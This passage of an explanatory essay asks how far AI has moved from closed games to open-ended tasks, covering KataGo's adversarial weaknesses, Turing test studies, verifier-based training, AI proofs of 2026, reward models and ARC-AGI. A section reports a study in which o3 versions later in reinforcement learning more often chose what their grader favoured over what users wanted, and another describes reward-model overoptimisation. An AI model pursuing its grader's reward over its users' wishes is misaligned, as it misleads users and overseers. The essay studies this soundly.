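KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. This defeated the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others, training new attackers against each. The strongest attacker they report against the KataGo trained on these positions won 92% of its games. For the second defence, they put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which attacker and defender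 took turns to improve, and the last attacker still won up to 90% of its games. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which lost 78% of its games to an attacker of the same kind. Each defence worked against the attacks that the defender had practised on but failed against slightly different rings. Human players find all these variations about equally easy to deal with.

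*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines the two types. The network substantially reduced the success rate of ring attacks from an average of about 70%, but Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as still vulnerable.

KataGo is still a strong player despite these results, since it beats professionals who play normally. The contest was also somewhat unfair, because the attacker could keep learning while KataGo's settings stayed fixed. A person who had lost a few games this way would have changed tactics. But KataGo had the full rules of a closed game and practice limited only by available computing power, and it still failed to learn something that amateurs pick up quickly. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the failure, because a program that plays only against its own style rarely explores positions that neither side would choose. If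 that is right, a machine that learns from experience instead of written rules is reliable only in the kinds of situation its experience covered, and a high average score won't show which situations those are.

### Hand-built worlds and lists of facts

Early language researchers wrote rules, as the builders of Deep Blue did. The most admired result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd finished at MIT around 1970. It controlled a simulated arm and table, with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on the table. A person could type an instruction to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box, and SHRDLU would work out what "it" and "the one" meant and carry out the instruction. It could also answer questions about why it had moved a block.

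SHRDLU could do this because Winograd had made its world small. A block had a shape, a size, a colour and a position, and no other properties. Each word corresponded to a small program that checked or changed these properties. To handle the word "put" with a real box, a program would also have to consider whether the box is full, can take the weight, or belongs to somebody else. Winograd could not have extended SHRDLU to an ordinary kitchen just by adding words, because each new object would have brought facts that affected the words already there. He later gave up on the approach.

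Another idea was to write the missing facts down. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, in formal logic. By 2017 it held about 25 million statements and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. It never came close to holding an ordinary conversation. Part of the trouble was that everyday facts have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. Birds fly, unless they are penguins, have a broken wing, or are dead. The program also has to find the few relevant statements among the 25 million when it needs them, which was Dreyfus's original objection to lists of facts.

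### Predicting the next word

Language models get their background knowledge in a different way. During training, the model receives a stretch of text up to a certain point and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) The training program then looks up the word that the writer actually used and calculates the loss, a penalty equal to

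$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to that word and ln is the natural logarithm.

If the last word of the sentence "She left the ice cream on the radiator, and when she came back it had melted" is hidden, a model that has learned little beyond English grammar might give "melted" a probability of 0.02, because dozens of other words would also be grammatical. Its loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.91. A better model might give "melted" a probability of 0.60, for a loss of about 0.51. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50 words would also have a loss of about 3.91, while a loss of 0.51 corresponds to fewer than two equally likely words.

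After each prediction, the training program calculates how each setting in the network affected the loss and shifts that setting slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The push towards the correct word is proportional to 1 − p, so it is stronger when the model gave that word a lower probability. It is 0.98 for the first model and 0.40 for the second. The loss uses the same formula as the second part of AlphaZero's, with a human writer's choice of word replacing the search's choice of move.

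Nobody has to state that radiators are hot or that ice cream melts. But unless something in the network serves the same purpose as those facts, it will keep receiving a high penalty on sentences about ice cream left on a radiator. At first it might use a cruder pattern, such as always predicting "melted" soon after "ice cream". That pattern fails when the ice cream is in the freezer or the radiator has been off all winter, so further training weakens it. The network also has far too few settings to store every sentence separately, so a change that improves predictions about ice cream on radiators, butter in the sun and snowmen in March reduces the total penalty more than one that helps with a single sentence.

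This partly solves the hard part of Dreyfus's horse race example, recognizing that an unlisted fact matters. A language model has been trained on many stories in which people with a grudge let somebody down, so if a user mentions that the jockey has fought with the owner, the model can pick this out as relevant.

A drawback of this method is that the loss rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true, and nothing in the network keeps facts separate the way database entries do. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, describes searching Google for the actor David Alan Grier. The AI-written summary combined two men with that name, describing Grier as an American actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy. Cyc might have contained nothing about either man, but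 a database with a separate entry for each would not have merged them so smoothly.

### What happened in the Turing tests

Conversation is a good test of whether machines still need written rules. In 1950 Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, and then with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, the interrogator had five minutes to chat with a human and an AI system side by side before choosing which one was human. The final analysis covers 1,023 games.

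One of the systems was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that runs on a short list of handwritten rules. The others were language models from OpenAI and Meta. Some of these received only a basic prompt, with instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, some recent news and details of the experiment. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, rarely claims to know things and mostly replies in fewer than five words.

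| System | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona scored 69% among the students and 76% on Prolific. Jones and Bergen had earlier published similar but weaker results from a simpler test, in which the interrogator talks to only one partner and judges whether it is human. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, against 66% for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and real people 67%. The version with two partners is harder for a machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person. Other researchers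 had tried that version with older models, and interrogators spotted the machine more than 90% of the time.

A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, because interrogators could only guess. A score of 73% means that they detected some difference between GPT-4.5 and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They mostly made small talk and judged by style, which may explain the mistake. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. That is probably why ELIZA, a set of rules from the 1960s, scored about as well as the vastly more capable GPT-4o.

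The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score, which raises the question of whether the people who wrote it deserve the credit. Jones and Bergen dismiss this too quickly as "a distinction without a difference", on the grounds that people also wrote ELIZA and that a developer could train the persona into the model permanently. They had picked the persona after trying five prompts, and its instruction to keep replies very short gives the model fewer chances to reveal that it is a machine. Still, the persona contains no rules for answering any particular question. It describes a character in a few lines, and the model has to work out what that character would say about the weather or a psychology lecture, whereas ELIZA's rules specify the actual replies.

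The test was also short and in some ways easy for the machine. A typical game had eight messages in total, and the interrogators were not experts and earned nothing extra for being right. Those who said something bizarre, or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, did best. The result is good evidence that a machine can make small talk for five minutes without rules for small talk, but weak evidence that it could pass as human in a longer conversation with someone determined to identify it.

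Rapaport attributes much of the disagreement over such tests to differences between judges. He argues that there is no single Turing test, only many tests that resemble Turing's. A judge he calls credulous has a friendly chat and accepts the partner as intelligent if nothing seems wrong, while an incredulous judge is an expert who probes for particular weaknesses. He says language models pass with credulous judges and fail with incredulous ones. Turing asked only for an average interrogator, so Rapaport's expert applies a stricter standard than Turing did.

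Rapaport thinks that passing the Turing test depends as much on the judge as on the machine. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, where the winner depends partly on whether the judges like blue cheese. He also thinks that how a machine produces its answers is irrelevant to whether it passes, since we judge other people by their words and actions without looking at their neurons. Passing is therefore a poor proof of intelligence, but it matters in practice because people tend to trust a machine they think is intelligent. This trust worries Rapaport, and the case of the two Griers illustrates why.

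Rapaport lists 18 abilities that an incredulous judge might look for, such as making and carrying out plans, revising beliefs, remembering earlier conversations and caring about truth. He wrote in January 2026 that language models could not make plans and only reacted to prompts. That was doubtful, because developers were already running models as agents that plan and carry out work over many steps. He admits that parts of his list may be out of date. But caring about truth bears on whether a model understands what it writes, which a five-minute chat could not settle.

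### Is prediction just another closed game?

Next-word prediction looks a lot like a game. The vocabulary is a fixed list of possible moves, a computer can calculate the exact score, and the training text sits in a file where nothing unforeseen can happen. One could therefore object that machines never entered human territory, because engineers turned language into a closed world with a score, where machines usually do well. Rapaport quotes the AI researcher Kartik Talamadupula, who similarly argues that the bar for a language model is always predicting the next token, and that "answering questions" or "logical reasoning" are just human interpretations of that.

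This is right as a description of training. Developers could do without written rules for conversation only because they had an automatic score to use instead. They gave up one feature of narrow tasks, written rules, by relying heavily on another, answers that a computer can check.

But the objection confuses how a model learns with what it can do afterwards. Rapaport replies that describing a language model as predicting the next word is like describing him as firing neurons while he writes an essay. The comparison shows that a low-level description can be true without ruling out a higher-level one, though it doesn't prove that a model reasons. A model's fixed vocabulary is also weak evidence that its task is closed. A novelist chooses from only 26 letters and some punctuation, yet writing a novel is still open-ended. Dreyfus said nobody could list the facts that matter in a situation, and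 a model's vocabulary doesn't list them.

Language also differs from chess in what the training score measures. AlphaZero's score measures winning, which is exactly what a chess player wants. A language model's loss measures only how well it predicted what somebody happened to write. "Had dripped all over the carpet" would be a sensible ending to the ice cream sentence, but the model would get a worse score for it. When the café owner asks for a reply to an angry customer, the owner wants the customer to calm down and come back, which next-word prediction never measured. A model that writes a good reply has applied a skill learned on a task with an exact score to a task without one. AlphaZero never did this, and could not even use its chess skill to play shogi.

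Taken strictly, the objection would also rule out every machine that learns, since all of them adjust their settings to improve some score. No performance could then count as crossing the barrier, so no evidence could test the sceptic's claim.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Simon's work suggests asking how much people had done before the machine started. People had formalised everything for SHRDLU and Cyc, but almost nothing for language models. Language models instead learn from an enormous amount of text, whose writers had already noticed what mattered in countless situations. The models should do worse on things few people have written down, such as how one particular café deals with its regulars.

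A language model also cannot get more training material the way AlphaZero did. AlphaZero could play as many games as it needed, and the rules of chess determined the result of each one. A language model can produce unlimited text, but no such rules determine whether the text is good. To train models beyond imitating human writing, developers needed another way to score their answers, which is much easier to find for a mathematical proof than for a letter to an angry customer.

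## Tasks whose answers can be checked, and tasks that need a judge

When a mathematical problem has a known answer, developers can score a model's attempts with a verifier, a mechanical procedure that determines whether an answer is right. The verifier might compare a number with an answer key, run a program against tests, or check a proof line by line. Nobody has to explain how to solve the problem, and the model doesn't have to copy a human solution.

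### Learning from a verifier

Take the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 40. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, uses such a problem as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, with full working. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. The verifier compares each final number with 40 and gives a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.
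3. The training program works out how far each reward is above or below the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network so that the words in above-average attempts become more likely and the words in below-average attempts become less likely.

Suppose two of the eight attempts reach 40. One subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5, then adds back the 10 numbers that it subtracted twice. The other notices that the last digit has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, which leaves four numbers in every ten. Most of the failed attempts forget to add back the 10 and answer 30. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The training program then gives each attempt an advantage,

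$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the average and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Here $\sigma$ is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. Both successful methods become more likely, although nobody told the model about either of them.

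If only one attempt in eight had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. It also gives full credit to an attempt where two mistakes cancel out, because the verifier checks only the final number.

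Unlike next-word prediction, this method makes a word more likely if it was part of a successful attempt, even if no person would have written it. This gives a language model something like AlphaZero's ability to improve on human examples, as long as there is a verifier.

### The checkability thesis

In 2025 two well-known AI researchers argued that checking had become the main thing that determines what AI can learn. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, started from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Other tasks are the other way round, since it can take longer to verify every fact in an essay than to write it. In the summary by NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, Wei's law holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually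 do every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify if:

- it has an objectively right answer;
- each check takes seconds;
- many answers can go through the check at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks real quality;
- the check can rank answers as better or worse.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar claim in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. He calls verifiability "the new most predictive feature" of what neural networks can learn to do well. He says it is about how far an AI can practise a task. To practise, the AI must be able to start again, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each.

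According to this thesis, the most important of Simon's six conditions for a well-structured problem is the first, a definite test of success. This condition also explains why the café owner's booking app and the reply to the angry customer are such different tasks for a machine. A program can test thousands of versions of the app overnight. The owner can send this customer only one reply, may wait weeks to see whether the customer comes back, and even then won't know whether the reply was the reason.

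The thesis is less precise than the word "law" suggests. Wei gives no date by which AI will do the checkable tasks, so if AI fails at one, a defender can always say that the task wasn't solvable or that AI needs more time. Karpathy's later version is easier to test. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of a talk he gave in 2026, reports that he expects AI to automate everything eventually and thinks verifiability mainly sets the order, which would make it a poor candidate for a permanent barrier.

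The same talk contains evidence that checkability alone does not determine how well AI performs a task. OpenAI's GPT-4 played chess far better than GPT-3.5, which Karpathy attributes to the data OpenAI chose to train it on. Chess results were equally easy to check for both models, so checkability cannot explain the difference. Companies tend to build training material for tasks where answers are easy to check and customers will pay, such as programming, so it is hard to tell how much of AI's skill at those tasks comes from checkability and how much from the investment.

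The thesis also fails to distinguish between two situations that *Rethinking verifiability* separates. In the first, a program can check the model's answer to the problem it has to solve, such as a coding task that comes with tests. In the second, developers can check answers only to related problems, such as old competition questions with an answer key, and hope the skill carries over. An unsolved mathematics problem has no answer key, so the results of 2026 depended partly on skill carrying over.

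### The mathematics of 2026

In mid-2025, AI's most prominent achievement in mathematics was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open research problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the manuscripts came from a single prompt to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that an average result took three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

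The model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems in all, so the model fully solved about 6% of a set that no mathematician had been able to answer.

The most striking October result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a "real" and an "imaginary" part) as its input. The function's zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians knew that all the zeros in question have a real part between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that the real part is always exactly ½. Before October, nobody had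 ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this with the single prompts of October, because Alpöge used his own expertise to steer Claude through many rounds of attempts. According to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he led the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Unlike the October papers, which show what a model can do mostly alone, the proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

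Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Two weeks later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists count two spaces as the same if a continuous map matches their points one to one and the reverse map is also continuous. A stricter standard requires both maps to be smooth, with no kinks or infinitely steep places. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which is smooth and reversible, but whose reverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere by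 the looser standard also matches it by the stricter one. The model constructed spaces that match it only by the looser standard.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen within six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. The count includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI.

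Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by trying many candidates until one works, are a minority of the AI results. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, Leech and colleagues count 78 out of 372, or 21%. Counterexamples can also be hard to check. To show that one of the new four-dimensional spaces differs from the sphere, the model had to rule out every possible smooth map between them, which can't be done by trial and error.

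These results fit the thesis well, since no other field has such a reliable verifier. However, AI still hasn't solved some problems whose answers are easy to check, even though easy checking helps with training. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems for which a program can check any proposed answer. One is to find elliptic curves (a type of equation) with a large "rank", a measure of how many solutions they have. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the race to find such curves shows AI's current limits.

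### What Lean checks

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and a wrong proof can convince expert readers for years. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes out the theorem, the definitions and every step of the argument. A program checks that each step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and results it has already checked. About 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean proof.

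The proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists only in this form and runs to 17 million lines. No person could read it all, but several independent checking programs have confirmed every step. As Williams notes, the proof could be wrong only if all of them had unnoticed bugs. A single checker is more likely to accept a false proof. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* records a bet that within a year some false "proof" will get past both AI and human scrutiny.

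People still have to make sure that Lean has checked the right theorem, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types a definition of "prime" that includes every odd number. The theorem becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless. Checking the formal statement is usually a small job. The statement of OpenAI's October result on the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard library, so a mathematician can check it without following the 199-page paper.

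### Is research mathematics open-ended?

Checking a formal proof is mechanical. Finding one is too, in principle, because a computer could list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. But if there were 100 options at each step, a proof of just 50 steps would have 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If the statement had no proof, the computer would search forever. One of the October papers proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. No procedure is certain to work on such equations, so whoever works on them needs ideas.

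Dreyfus classed proofs of this sort as complex formal, like chess, so in his terms the results of 2026 continue Deep Blue's victory. But Deep Blue's engineers wrote down which ideas might be relevant in chess, and nobody did that for these models. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used the trick in two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". The trick was already in published papers, but the model recognised where it would help, and Dreyfus thought no one could program a machine to recognise that kind of relevance.

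Mathematics may involve more than proving theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) discusses the mathematician Bill Thurston's saying that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. Bessis describes his own second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. Lean could check such a proof in moments, but it can't check whether the preliminaries were worth inventing.

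By this standard the machines did less well. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), says a senior colleague tried to read the October release's solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it as a journal editor. Alpöge tried to get a readable account of the Riemann proof from Claude, but the attempts came to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to share them. He expects others to simplify the argument soon. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 cases, they would find many new uses for them. So far AI is much better at producing valid proofs, which a verifier can check, than illuminating ones, which need a judge.

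### Training with a judge

Most writing, advice and design has no verifier at all, so developers use substitutes. The oldest one is human preference. People read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores of answers A and B into a prediction:

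$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If one reply to the angry customer scores 2 and another scores 1, the formula predicts that about 73% of people will prefer the first. Reinforcement learning then works as before, with this score replacing the verifier's 1 or 0. People might compare tens of thousands of answers, and the reward model can then score millions.

A language model trained against a reward model learns to produce whatever scores well, including answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models that imitated it. As a language model optimised its answers against a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, but its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.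 Proof checkers are much less prone to this problem, because a proof that passes is almost always valid.

Developers can also break a vague standard into a rubric, or list of specific criteria. A rubric for the café's reply might require that it apologise for the lost booking, offer a definite remedy, avoid blaming the customer and stay under 150 words. Each criterion is easier to judge than whether the letter is good, much as Simon's architect designs a house by solving one small problem at a time. However, a letter could meet all four criteria and still sound cold. Another language model usually does the grading. Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models with rubrics on medical and scientific questions and got better results than with a single overall rating from a model. This suggests that developers can make some tasks more checkable than they look, but the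 medical test also used rubrics, so it rewarded the same sort of answer as the training did.

### Evidence from creative writing

Creative writing is hard to grade because readers disagree about what is good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and compared the answers of many language models. Individual models repeated themselves, and models from different companies gave very similar answers. When the team asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Reward models and language models used as graders matched human ratings less well when people's tastes differed.

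If a grader learns the average reader's taste, training a model against it gives little reward for writing that some readers would love and others would hate. That may explain part of why models' answers are so similar, though the models also learned from much the same text. A user who sees only one answer may think it original. The similarity is visible only when someone compares many answers, which ordinary grading doesn't do.

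*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is less favourable to the checkability thesis. Writers with graduate training and three leading AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared the passages without knowing who or what had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples alone, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and lower numbers favour the humans.

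The team then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. Now the experts preferred the AI passages, with odds ratios of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style.

The improvement came from more next-word prediction on well-chosen text, without a verifier for good prose, so the weak first result was not a fixed limit caused by the lack of one. A narrower form of the thesis could still hold, because the model was imitating styles that authors had already invented, and a 450-word passage doesn't have to sustain a plot. A verifier can reward a mathematical proof that uses a new method, but nothing in this experiment could reward a new style.

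### Learning to please the grader

A model trained against a judge may learn to do the task well, or it may learn to produce what the judge favours. Both lead to high scores, so scores alone can't tell them apart. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Versions from later in the run more often did what the grader favoured.

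The result shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's preference for what the grader rewards over what the user wants. It doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because it comes from one run of one model and the researchers planted the conflict themselves. The preference hardly matters for a formal proof, because the checker accepts only a valid argument, which is also what the mathematician wants. It matters somewhat more for software, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests left out. It matters most for work like the reply to the angry customer, where a grader can reward a warm tone and a prompt apology but cannot check whether the customer came back.

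## Learning an unfamiliar task without instructions

A model that proves a theorem or answers a customer starts from an instruction and has usually practised on many similar tasks. People can often learn a task without instructions or practice. Someone who picks up a strange gadget will press a few buttons, see what happens, and soon work out what it is for. In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, and proposed a way to measure it.

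### Chollet's measure

AI researchers usually measured skill, such as how well a program played chess. Chollet thought this was a mistake because developers can "buy" skill, in the words of ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded. They can build knowledge into the system, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or have it practice extensively, as DeepMind did when AlphaZero played 44 million games. A high score at a familiar task may therefore reveal very little about how well the system would learn a new one.

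Chollet's formula divides what a system achieves by what it had to work with. In simplified form it is

$$I = \operatorname{average}_{T}\left[\,w_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

where the average runs over a chosen range of tasks $T$, and $w_T$ is the value of reaching a set level of skill at a task. $G_T$ is the generalisation difficulty, or how much of the solution goes beyond what the practice examples contain. $P_T$ stands for priors, the useful information about the task that the system had at the start. $E_T$ stands for experience, the useful information it received while learning. (The full formula also averages over different ways of teaching the task.)

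Suppose two programs reach the same level at a new game, with $w$ at 1, $G$ at 0.5 and $P$ at 0.2 for both. The first needs little experience, 0.3, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The second needs far more, 4.8, so it scores 0.5/(0.2 + 4.8), or 0.1. By this measure the first is ten times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them through the shortest computer program that solves a task, and no algorithm can find that program in every case. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions his definition, asking whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence. That is enough for asking whether AI has crossed a barrier, since learning without instructions is a definite ability whether or not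 it is the whole of intelligence.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, approximates the measure by limiting priors and experience. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in every pair might be the first with the holes in its shapes filled in yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as knowing that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

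ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how people and AI systems did on the earlier ARC puzzles. People took about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first set. The program that won a competition in 2020 solved about 20% by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. Language models that answered straight away did poorly, even as developers made them much larger. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which could reason at length before answering. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes. The best competition entry that year reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25%.

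Developers probably also produced some of this skill through targeted training. They can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, even a hidden test contains little that is new to the model. ARC Prize believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those codes, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours.

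Faisal also mentions a network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. It scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the previous year's winning score. Such a small network is very unlikely to have any general intelligence, so its result supports a worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that these puzzles are peculiar because each has a single correct solution, which is found by looking for the simplest rule.

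### Games that don't explain themselves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Each has at least six levels, and the designers checked that a million random moves would not complete any level after the first.

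In one game, the player has to copy a small picture in the corner of the screen by turning a container and dipping it in paint. A new player sees only coloured squares. They have to find out that one key turns the container and another dips it, and then realise that the picture is the goal.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

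where $h$ is the number of moves in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the player took. If the baseline is 20 moves, a player who takes 20 scores 100%, one who takes 40 scores 25%, and one who takes 200 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing. The squaring heavily penalises trial and error. Thinking is free, because only moves that affect the game count.

The baseline was originally the second-best human player on each level. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player, according to its report *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. The old baseline sometimes rewarded luck, since on at least one level an early choice could rule out the shortest route before the player had any way of knowing. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a very efficient level could make up for a slightly inefficient one. Together, these changes raised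 scores by only about half a percentage point.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is much better than a typical person's. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans score 100%, but this means only that at least two of the testers who tried each game completed it. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games show that people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. The median baseline also leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level.

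### Why models scored under 1% in the spring

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their attempts and finds three common kinds of failure.

Most often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it to complete the task. In the painting game, Opus had found the key for turning the container by move four and the key for dipping it by move six, but it never combined them to copy the picture.

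Models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to knock out bricks, and wasted moves testing ideas from Breakout.

A model could complete a level without having learned the game. Opus completed the first level of one game in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets.

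These failures suggest that the models were poor at forming a theory from observations and correcting it, though the test setup may have caused some of them. In July 2026 OpenAI pointed out that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes on them, but the harness began deleting the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

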